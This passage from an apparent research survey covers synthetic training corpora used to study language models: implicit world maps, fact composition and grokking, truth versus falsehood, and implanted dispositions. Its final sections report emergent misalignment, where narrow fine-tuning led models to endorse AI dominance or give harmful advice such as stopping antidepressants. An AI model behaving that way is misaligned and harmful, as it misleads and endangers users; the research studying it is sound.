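The model trained on shortest routes found the actual shortest route for 97 percent of new trips, despite its low scores on the new tests. But the low scores have practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. With random detours at 1 percent of turns, the two models trained on shortest routes completed only 52 to 69 percent of trips validly. With detours at 10 percent, they completed 8 percent or less. The random-walk model still completed 74 percent with detours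 at three quarters of turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one fitted. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. About 20 percent of the routes used for that map were invalid, because they had chosen starts and destinations at random instead of using typical trips. As a control, they added random mistakes to the same share of correct routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone didn't explain the model's errors.

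But the compression score is very strict. Vafa and colleagues generated 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a pair failed if the model gave any token in any of them a probability below 1 percent. If each continuation has 50 steps and errors are independent, an error at one step in 2,000 would fail about half of all pairs. The random-walk model's score of 50 percent could therefore come from rare errors in a fairly good map. When tested only one token ahead, the same model scored 100 percent.

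*World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply from September 2026, examines the inside of the random-walk model and reports that it contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan. The paper argues that a map drawn from the model's routes can't disprove this, because its flaws may come from the mechanisms that locate the model on the internal map and guide it to its destination. One of these mechanisms works like a compass. When the researchers disabled it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

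The two sides partly use different definitions of recovery. Vafa and colleagues define it by the sequences a model allows, so the random-walk model fails whatever it represents internally. That definition would probably suit a driver who needs directions. But the reply's evidence is more relevant to whether training on next tokens can produce a map inside a network. That evidence doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes, which did far worse on distinction and detours.

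Models with different internal structures can also perform equally well. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), models predict grid walks that must reach a target within a limited number of steps. In transformers, the first attention block extracts the position relative to the target and the time remaining, and later layers turn these into a prediction. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, reach the same optimal loss without a separate extraction stage.

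Vafa's group later proposed, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), testing a trained model by repeatedly fitting it to small synthetic datasets and examining how it extrapolates from them. If a model trained on planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, for instance, its extrapolations should be consistent with Newton's laws. Other researchers have changed how models are trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective produces a map of Manhattan that is more consistent with the real one.

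### Random play and expert play

Li and colleagues also trained a model on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship Othello games and kept the rest for validation. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, so it seemed somewhat worse than the model trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues found a much larger difference. The championship model scored 0 percent on their compression test, while the random-game model scored 98 percent. When they replaced 10 percent of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, only 5 percent of its games remained valid, compared with 97 percent for the random-game model.

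Coverage is a likely reason. Good players visit a small part of the possible positions and prefer some legal moves to others, so a model can lower its loss a lot by learning what good players usually do. Random players reach many unusual positions and follow no strategy, so a model can predict their moves mainly by learning which moves are legal.

However, the random corpus is also more than 100 times as large. Yuan and Søgaard trained separate models on 20,000 championship games and 20,000 random games, and all seven models trained from scratch made fewer illegal moves with championship games. GPT-2's error rate was 17.7 percent with championship games and 26.8 percent with random games. They tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, so this may only mean that expert moves are easier to imitate.

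The Manhattan corpora give some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. The model trained on routes with altered distances was much larger and had ten times as many training routes as the one trained on shortest routes, but its compression score was no better. A fair comparison would use equal amounts of both kinds of data and the same test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) includes chess models trained on 500,000 high-quality games and on 500,000 random ones.

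Random play is useful for testing as well as training. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) requires models to reconstruct the exact position after each move, and includes random games to test whether they can do so in positions unlike those in human games. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules instead of the players. Some of its corpora mix games played under two sets of rules, with 20 million games from each set.

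### Facts that a model can combine

In a graph of facts, the hidden rule connects one fact to another. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated a random graph of 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which gives 40,000 *basic facts*. The generator also combines these into *derived facts*. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the derived fact is "Barack wife born 1964", which omits Michelle's name. The corpus uses an arbitrary token for each entity and relation, so the model can't use the meaning of words to predict the facts.

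Wang and colleagues trained the model on all the basic facts, but on only some of the facts derived from 95 percent of them. They could then test whether it could derive new combinations of facts from that 95 percent, and whether it could combine facts from the other 5 percent, which it had only ever seen on their own.

The eight-layer model fitted the training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but it was right about no more than 9.2 percent of the new combinations of familiar facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was nearly perfect. This late generalization is known as *grokking*. Accuracy on the facts in the separate group was still zero after 2 million steps.

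The model generalized sooner when the training data had more derived facts per basic fact. The results above are for a ratio of 7.2. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 percent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no such difference. But the highest possible ratio in this graph is about 19, so at a ratio of 18 the model trains on almost every derived fact. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of training on most of the possible combinations.

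Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two ways to fit the data. The model can memorize every fact, which at a ratio of 7.2 means storing about 310,000 of them. It can also store only the basic facts and look up two in sequence, which takes at most two copies of each, or 76,000 in total. The model memorizes first because that is easier to learn. But training also includes *weight decay*, which pushes parameters to be smaller and gradually favors the second method because it stores less. As expected, stronger weight decay made the model generalize sooner.

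The two copies also explain why the separate group fails. By comparing and swapping activations, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers look up Barack's wife and the upper layers look up when she was born. A fact can therefore serve as the second step only if it is stored in the upper layers. Training doesn't push the model to store a fact there if it never serves as a second step in the training data, and the upper layers can't access what the lower layers have stored. Sharing parameters across layers improved the results.

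Comparisons don't have this problem. When the model compared the ages of two entities, it looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose ages had appeared only as basic facts. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models did little better than chance when asked which of two majors was luckier. Wang and colleagues trained for much longer, included comparisons from the start, and used facts that were strings of a few tokens instead of whole biographies. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

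In a harder version, the corpus contained no ages for some entities, only comparisons with others. The model answered 99.3 percent of the questions about these entities correctly. Wang and colleagues found that it had inferred most of the missing ages, so, like the Othello model, it had recovered a hidden state.

Later studies confirm that the model needs to see facts in combination. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds that models can learn two-step inference from a corpus with no basic facts, though including them speeds up learning. Generalizing the second step depends on having seen particular kinds of combination. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) raises the ratio of derived to basic facts in a set of questions based on Wikipedia and reports grokking once the ratio is high enough.

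In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on reasoning chains of two, three and four steps. As the number of steps increased, the amount of training data a model needed grew exponentially and the number of layers it needed grew linearly. Presenting the data in a planned order reduced the amount needed but didn't remove the problem.

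## True and false statements in the same corpus

The web contains conflicting answers to many questions, with no labels showing which are right. Training on this text rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether the sentence is true or false. Researchers have built corpora with deliberate contradictions to test which answer a model trained on them tends to give. Some corpora also vary the framing, for instance by naming the source of each statement.

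### One problem, two solutions

The simplest design has no sources. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so the model can't use frequency or style to tell which solution is correct.

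In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. If the problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. A wrong solution might contain an error in the last step and end with 2x + 11. In another version, a *coherent false rule* produces the same mistake in every problem of a type. For example, the generator might always multiply only the first term in a bracket, which here gives 6x + 5 and then 2x + 5.

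Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. *Pair accuracy* is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher probability. With random errors, Krestnikov's largest model (86 million parameters) reached a pair accuracy of 87.4 percent, which looks like a strong preference for the truth.

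That figure is misleading because each problem has one correct solution but many possible wrong ones (12 on average in this corpus). A model might learn only that half of all solutions are wrong, without being able to predict which error will come up. It would then give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and split the rest among 12 wrong ones, at about 4 percent each. The correct solution would be more probable than the wrong one in every pair, so pair accuracy would be 100 percent, even though the model would be as likely to produce a wrong solution as the correct one.

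Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

The sum includes every wrong solution the generator could have written for that problem. The imaginary model scores 50 percent, and so does a model that has memorized which error came with each problem, since it gives half the probability to that error and none to the others. A share above 50 percent therefore indicates a preference for the correct solution, however many forms the errors can take.

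| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Coherent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model does prefer correct solutions to random errors, but only by 9 points more than chance, where pair accuracy suggests 37.

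None of the smaller models shows a preference in this corpus. Their shares are well below 50 percent, but this doesn't mean that they prefer errors, because small models also put some probability on wrong solutions absent from their training data. Krestnikov checked this on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100 percent. The largest model scored 99.7 percent and the smallest only 64.1 percent, so a weak preference in the small models could go undetected. In a second corpus with a different generator, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6 percent) and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

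The splitting that distorts pair accuracy can still help a model that outputs its most likely answer. Even with no preference for the truth, such a model can often give the right answer if the wrong ones are all different. When the models wrote out solutions themselves, those trained on random errors solved 31 to 53 percent of the problems, depending on their size, while those trained on a coherent false rule solved 21 to 36 percent.

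### Consistent errors and a withdrawn explanation

When the false rule is coherent, models of every size are about as likely to assign the higher probability to the false solution as to the correct one. The shares in the last column of the table are slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false rule tends to produce shorter solutions, and shorter texts usually have a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3 percent. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus of the same kind, also stayed within one percentage point of 50 percent.

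When both answers are equally consistent, models prefer the more frequent one. The smallest model preferred the false rule in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions used it, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because the false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors gain much less from being common. When each problem came with four different errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1 percent, while frequency alone would predict 20 percent.

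Krestnikov also tried this with Wikipedia paragraphs, consistently replacing names, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. With random replacements, they preferred it in about 70 percent. But a typical paragraph contains eight names, so there are far too many false versions to add up, and the 70 percent may come entirely from splitting.

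The first version of the paper explained the difference between random and coherent errors in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a probable token takes fewer bits to encode. Correct solutions follow from a compact set of rules, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as compact as the correct one, so a model should learn it equally well. The theory also predicts that a model's bias toward the truth grows with the complexity of the false system.

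One experiment seemed to confirm this. Krestnikov used several false rules for each type of problem, and the generator picked one at random each time. Going from one false rule to two raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47 to 79 percent. But the share stayed at about 48 percent, so the entire increase came from splitting the wrong answers between two rules. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90 percent while the share fell to 39 percent.

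Another experiment used a single rule that adds a number from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the first multiplication in a problem. A longer table makes the rule more complicated without adding errors to the corpus. As the table grew, the 86-million-parameter model's share rose from 56 to 72 percent against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 percent against every error the table could produce. The model apparently hadn't learned the longer tables and spread its probability over several entries, which again made each error look weak on its own.

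Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models of every size have this preference, and that coherent errors do better than chance. Compression is now only the motivation for his experiments.

Whether a model can predict the error does seem to matter. For models with 418 million parameters or more, Krestnikov scored the correct solution against the same set of possible errors throughout and changed only how the generator chose among them. When the generator chose at random, the correct solution's share was about 54 to 57 percent. When a single visible digit in the problem determined the error, the share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether the models shifted toward the false system or only became less confident in the correct answer. The correct solution was still more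 likely than the error that the digit selected.

One exception is a table with a single entry. It always adds the same number, so it is also a coherent false rule, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6 percent in the largest of the original models and 62.6 percent in the smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps a false rule does worse when it appears alongside correct mathematics in the same text, since this rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Another of his experiments is consistent with this. When he made problems with coherent errors depend on checks from another area of mathematics, the smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent, although he didn't measure the share.

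### Using one statement to judge the next

In Krestnikov's corpus, the mathematics is the only evidence of whether a solution is correct. In ordinary writing, the surrounding text may also help, because a page with one factual error is probably more likely to contain others. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model can benefit from this correlation.

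Each text in their corpus states two facts in four tokens, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "nationality of Churchill", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that ignores the first fact can do no better than to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first fact can be certain of the second when the first is correct, and can spread its guesses evenly when it isn't. With a large number of possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss on the last token by

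H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent of them are.

To see how a network could do the checking, Ravfogel and colleagues simplified it to a single layer in which attention gives equal weight to every token so far. The network represents each token as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and uses separate directions for reading a token and for predicting it. After training, the layer handles the two tokens of the first fact in opposite ways:

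- "Capital of France" adds the direction for predicting "Paris" and subtracts the direction for reading "capital of France".
- "Paris" subtracts the direction for predicting "Paris" and adds the direction for reading "capital of France", the subject it belongs to.

For a true fact, these contributions cancel. If the text says "Rome" instead of "Paris", the second token adds the directions for Rome and Italy, so all four contributions remain. If the reading and predicting directions have strengths α₁ and β₁ for the subject and α₂ and β₂ for the attribute, the squared length of the sum is smaller for a true fact than for a false one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. When all four strengths are 1, the squared length is 0 for a true fact and 4 for a false one.

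The next operation is *normalization*, which rescales the whole vector to a standard length. After a true fact, the vector contains little besides the prediction that Churchill was British, so rescaling strengthens that prediction. After a false fact, the leftovers take up much of the length, and the prediction becomes weaker. In the simplified network, one of the leftovers is also a prediction of "Paris", which ends up exactly as likely as "British". Normalization also allows a linear probe to separate true from false texts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalization, no linear probe on the first attribute could separate them in this network.

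They then trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99 percent of the texts true. Within 1,000 training steps, the model had memorized the facts and predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. After about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million texts, a probe could suddenly tell true from false. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false fact. This second phase comes later when false texts are rarer, presumably because checking the first fact then helps less.

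The simplified network learned the cancellation even when every text was true. A model that could also adjust its attention did not learn it, because it learned to ignore the first fact. Some false texts therefore seem necessary for a more realistic network to learn the cancellation.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained models with up to nine layers on simple English sentences. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, already trained on web text. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the average difference between its activations on true and false sentences generally made the correct answer more likely again. This is consistent with the toy mechanism, but they don't claim that Llama uses the same one.

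It's less certain how strongly false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite as evidence 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would then contain a "false" event, so the result is weak evidence that misinformation clusters.

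The toy model also can only use frequency to tell correct attributes from wrong ones. The correct attribute usually follows its subject, while any particular wrong attribute is rare. If half of the texts gave the correct capitals and the other half gave each country a fixed wrong one, the model could still learn that the two kinds of text differ, but nothing in the corpus would show which kind was true.

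### Agents who are usually right

A model may also be able to use a statement's source to tell whether it is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models group sources with similar habits into *personas*. If the truthful sources have enough in common to form a persona, a model can use it to separate true statements from false ones, even on subjects it has never seen a particular source discuss.

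To test this, they generated equations that begin with the name of the *agent* who wrote them:

*a* | *x* op *y* = *z*

Here *a* is the agent and op is one of several invented operators, each of which has a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 for a writer who gets it right and 1 for one who gets it wrong. The generator picks the agent, the operator and the two numbers with equal probability, and then sets

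*z* = op⁺(*x*, *y*) with probability *p*(*a*, op), and *z* = op⁻(*x*, *y*) otherwise,

where op⁺ is the true meaning and op⁻ the false one. For a truthful agent, *p* is between 0.8 and 1 for every operator, and for an untruthful agent it is between 0 and 0.2. No agent is always right or always wrong. The model has four layers and a width of 128, and trains from scratch.

In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared two corpora with four agents each. In one, two agents were truthful and two were untruthful. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so none was reliable in general. They probed the model's activations at the equals sign to predict whether its answer would be truthful. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing which agent was right about which operator. The probe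 did better on the corpus with a truthful group, and its results there varied much less.

A second experiment tested whether the model could predict how agents would use an operator they had never used in the training data. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. D was untruthful on all three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were in between. When A and B were always truthful and C was always untruthful, the model tended to use the fourth operator's true meaning for G and its false meaning for D.

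In the comparison corpus, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. A model trained on this corpus showed no clear pattern, and even tended to give G, the most truthful of the new agents, the false meaning. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the agent most similar to G on the other operators, which used the false meaning of the fourth. The model seems to copy the behavior of the most similar agent, which leads to truthful answers only if truthful agents resemble one another.

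Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model computes one answer or both, by training probes to predict each answer's digit at the first position where the true and false answers differ. The probes predicted the true answer's digit correctly in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false answer's digit in 79 to 96 percent, for truthful and untruthful agents alike. Control probes for the answers of unrelated operators reached only about 46 and 25 percent. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and select one according to the agent. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts.

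However, the labels "true" and "false" are arbitrary in these corpora. In the first experiment, every operator computes *x* + *y* plus a constant, with one random constant for its true meaning and another for its false one. If the researchers swapped the labels, the two pairs of agents would switch roles, but the corpus would be of the same kind. The model learned that the agents form two groups and which group each agent belongs to. Agents who shared the same false beliefs would form a persona just as easily.

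Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether real models' personas reflect truth or only features that often go with it, such as a formal style. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a model already trained on the web, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automated judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to their own ratings. A truthful persona would explain this, but the model could also have improved by answering "no" more often, because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

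The toy corpus is simpler than the web in other ways. Each agent has a name tag, whereas a model trained on web pages must often infer the source from the text. The truthful agents share nearly all their beliefs, and the true and false answers are equally easy to compute. Krestnikov's results suggest that making them equally easy matters a great deal, because correct solutions had an advantage only when the errors were harder to predict.

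### Tags for reliable and unreliable sources

The agent's name appears in each of these equations, so the model can answer differently for each agent. It would be more useful if a model learned more from a reliable source during training, and could still use the facts when nobody mentioned the source. The corpus of invented people in the first section, with its reliable Register and unreliable Gazette, could test this, because the questions about people don't mention either paper.

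Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a web-trained model. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". Questions use only the alias ("What did xyz do?"), and separate texts called definitions connect it to the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word of each definition, here "qwerty", is a *tag*, a random string that stands for the source.

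In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with the reliable tag always agree with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag never do. For example, "abc" might be Socrates in a definition with the unreliable tag, but someone who lived in the United Kingdom in the answers. In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag and all of them correct.

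The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. During training, the model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so it had evidently memorized both but could use one kind better. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how the model learned from later texts.

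They also made the tags less dependable. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on the definitions that agreed with the questions. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one 5 percent, the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, although it had trained on five questions about each alias that could have shown which definitions were true.

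Krasheninnikov and colleagues also defined some of the new aliases with a tag that hadn't appeared in the first stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one, which complicates the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. They have no explanation for this result. It would make more sense if the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but when they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one.

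The effect also appeared without web training, in a small model trained from scratch. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question was whether that number was in a list of eight. The reliable tag again led to better answers, though the difference was slight. Among the web-trained Pythia models, the effect became noticeable only at about a billion parameters, probably because the main experiment requires the model to have learned facts about the famous people, such as that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom.

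The effect largely disappears when the definitions give the person's name before the alias. This fits the reversal curse, because the questions give the alias and require the model to connect it to the person.

To explain this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag may change the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the matching questions would. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. They compared the two directions before the second stage and found them more similar for the reliable tag. Gradient descent may align the two directions more closely when it processes fewer texts at a time, and the effect did weaken with larger batches. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so this result is inconclusive.

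The model doesn't seem to store the tag and use it when answering questions about the alias. A linear probe trained on the model's activations during questions couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the model used the agent's name to choose between two answers. Here, the source seems to affect what the model learns, and it may leave no record that would allow the model to correct its answers if the source later turned out to be unreliable.

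### What the models use instead of truth

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave Joshi and colleagues' corpus with two pairs of agents unchanged. It would also leave Krestnikov's corpus with a coherent false rule nearly unchanged, where the only systematic difference that affected the results was length. In both cases, the true and false sides are equally consistent and equally frequent, and the models showed no sign of favoring the true side as such.

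In the other designs, swapping the labels would change the corpus, but only because the generator gave true statements some other advantage. In Krestnikov's corpus, correct solutions follow rules, while the random errors don't. In the corpus from Ravfogel and colleagues, correct attributes are far more frequent than any particular wrong one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a reliable tag that goes with definitions that help the model predict answers to questions. A model can lower its loss by learning any of these regularities, and would do so even if they favored falsehoods.

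These substitutes will often point in the right direction, because there is usually one correct answer and many ways to be wrong, and because people who get their facts from the world tend to agree. They stop working when a falsehood has the same advantages. A single false claim that many people repeat in the same form, such as a popular myth or coordinated propaganda, should be much harder for a model to reject than the same number of unrelated mistakes. If it comes from sources that are accurate about everything else, the source may even help it. (In real pretraining runs, a false statement can also simply sound plausible.)

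The experiments show less about what happens when the substitutes conflict. Krestnikov found that models favor a coherent false rule if it is more frequent, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can favor a good source over several contradicting answers, but neither varied both source and frequency. The Register and the Gazette could be used to test this. The generator could state each person's correct birthplace 100 times in the Gazette and one wrong birthplace 10 times in the Register, then vary the counts until the model switched from one source's answers to the other's.

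## Implanting behavioral tendencies in models trained from scratch

The generator made each of Joshi and colleagues' agents truthful or untruthful solely by choosing between two meanings of an operator. Researchers can use the same method to give a model a *disposition* (a tendency to respond in one way across many prompts) rather than knowledge of a fact. They give every prompt two possible answers, train the model to prefer one kind, and measure how far a change in that preference spreads.

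Much of the interest in implanting behavioral tendencies comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For instance, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have endorsed extremist politics and AI dominance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in various domains, but not after fine-tuning on good advice in the same domains.

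### Two answers to every prompt

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, presents the most complete toy version. It uses the hidden steps described in the first section, where each step stands for an idea and has its own small grammar. A *domain* is a set of 16 steps with a graph that gives the probability of moving from one step to another. To write a prompt, the generator takes a random walk of three to six steps through the graph and writes each step as two to five tokens.

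A *task* is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk, such as "give the last step". A few tokens at the start of the prompt identify the task. The generator writes the chosen step with a fresh sample from its grammar, so the model can't rely on copying tokens from the prompt. The domain corresponds to the topic of a real prompt, such as medicine, and the task to what the user wants, such as a summary.

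Each task has two rules, and each rule gives a coherent answer. In one task, the two answers are the last step and the first step. Askin and colleagues call one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", purely by convention.

World 1 combines 5 domains with 6 tasks, which gives 30 cells. World 2 has 10 domains and 12 tasks, and two of its domains appear only in the tests. To compare two domains, the researchers list the probability of moving from each step *i* to each step *j*, written *A*ᵢⱼ in one domain and *B*ᵢⱼ in the other, and compute

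similarity = 1 − Σ|*A*ᵢⱼ − *B*ᵢⱼ| / (Σ*A*ᵢⱼ + Σ*B*ᵢⱼ)

Identical domains score 1, and domains with no moves in common score 0.

Training has three stages. First, a GPT-2-small model trains from scratch on both kinds of answer (60 percent misaligned in World 1 and 50 percent in World 2). It then trains for 3,000 steps on aligned answers in every cell that isn't reserved for testing. Finally, it trains on misaligned answers in a single cell, for 10 steps in World 1 and 8 in World 2, with 16 examples per step. Emergent misalignment is the change in a cell's percentage of misaligned answers over the last stage. An answer that matches neither rule counts as incoherent, so a model that only becomes incoherent doesn't count as misaligned.

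### What 160 examples change

In World 1, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the "unique or repeated" task in one domain. In World 2, they used "last or first". The table gives the increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points, as a range across domains for World 1 and as an average for World 2.

| Task | "Aligned" answer | "Misaligned" answer | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
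| Unique or repeated | first step that occurs once | first step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 (trained) | 0 to 5 |
| Most or least frequent | most frequent step | least frequent step | 59 to 78 | 41 |
| Last or first | last step | first step | 28 to 39 | 37 (trained) |
| Extremes or middle | first and last steps | middle step | 11 to 21 | 34 |
| Second or penultimate | second and last steps | penultimate and first steps | 11 to 21 | 0 to 5 |
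| Majority or minority | step that fills over half of the walk | first other step | about 0 | 0 to 5 |

The domain made little difference to how much the trained task changed. In World 1, it changed about as much in a domain with a similarity of 0.01 as in the one used for fine-tuning. In World 2, it changed by 21 to 37 points even in the two domains whose steps the model had never seen. This isn't very surprising, since the task label and the rule are the same in every domain. The spread to other tasks is more interesting because those have their own labels and rules.

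Askin and colleagues attribute this spread to shared structure, such as choosing a step by its position or frequency, but the rules in their appendix don't fit this explanation well. When no step makes up more than half of the walk, the "majority or minority" task uses the last step as the aligned answer and the first step as the misaligned one. A step can't follow itself, so majorities must be rare, and the task nearly always has the same two answers as "last or first". Yet fine-tuning on "last or first" barely affected the "majority or minority" task. The model may have learned the two tasks separately because their labels differ, but then it's unclear why other tasks with different labels changed so much.

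The rules also suggest that fine-tuning changed something more general than the model's preference for one position. Most short walks probably contain no repeated step, and for those walks the aligned answer to "unique or repeated" is the first step and the misaligned answer is the last. Fine-tuning on this task therefore mostly taught the model to give the last step instead of the first. But in the "last or first" task, the same model then gave the first step more often, which is the misaligned answer there.

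World 2 also includes tasks designed to vary in similarity. Each divides the 64 steps into two sets of 32 and asks for the first step in the walk that belongs to one set or the other. Three of these tasks share 28, 24 and 16 of the 32 steps with the task used for fine-tuning. Misalignment spread more when either the tasks or the domains were similar, but it fell off much faster when the task changed than when the domain did. The comparison is a little uneven, because changing the task also changes the correct answer to some prompts, while changing the domain doesn't change the rule.

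In World 1, misalignment also spread further across domains for tasks that the aligned model answered more accurately. The relation weakened but persisted when the researchers divided the spread by the change in the trained cell. They suggest that the model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all. The evidence comes from only six tasks, and the aligned model was at least 88 percent accurate in every cell, so it had learned even the hardest tasks fairly well.

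### The same grid in ordinary language

Askin and colleagues built a similar grid in English, with three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 cells has 4,100 training prompts. In one prompt, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether to stop taking it. The misaligned answer tells the user to go ahead, while the aligned one recommends seeing the doctor who prescribed it.

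The researchers fine-tuned web-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one cell at a time. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A human annotator agreed with these judgments in 88 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the task.

As in the toy worlds, the task mattered more than the domain. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rate of misaligned answers over the whole grid was between 45.5 and 47.9 percent for every fine-tuning domain. By task, it ranged from 24.2 percent for summarization to 62.7 percent for tutoring. Misalignment was usually strongest when the test prompts had the same task as the fine-tuning data.

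The choice of domains may explain part of this. People seek practical guidance in medicine, finance and sports, so bad advice takes a similar form in all three. Summarization differs from advice because the passage limits what the model can plausibly write. The researchers found that, even within one task, prompts that left more room for coherent harmful answers produced more of them. The toy worlds can't show this effect because every toy prompt has exactly one misaligned answer.

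Misalignment was easier to reverse than to cause. Fine-tuning the web-trained models on aligned answers from almost any single cell brought their misalignment close to zero, including on other tasks. Askin and colleagues suspect this is partly because these models had already been through extensive safety training. Repeating the experiment in the toy worlds would help test this, because researchers can control the length of the alignment stage there.

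### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The change took only 160 examples, which are very unlikely to be enough to teach a new skill. The toy model had already learned both answers in pretraining, so fine-tuning probably changed only which one it used. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this idea on models whose original skills they knew in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023).

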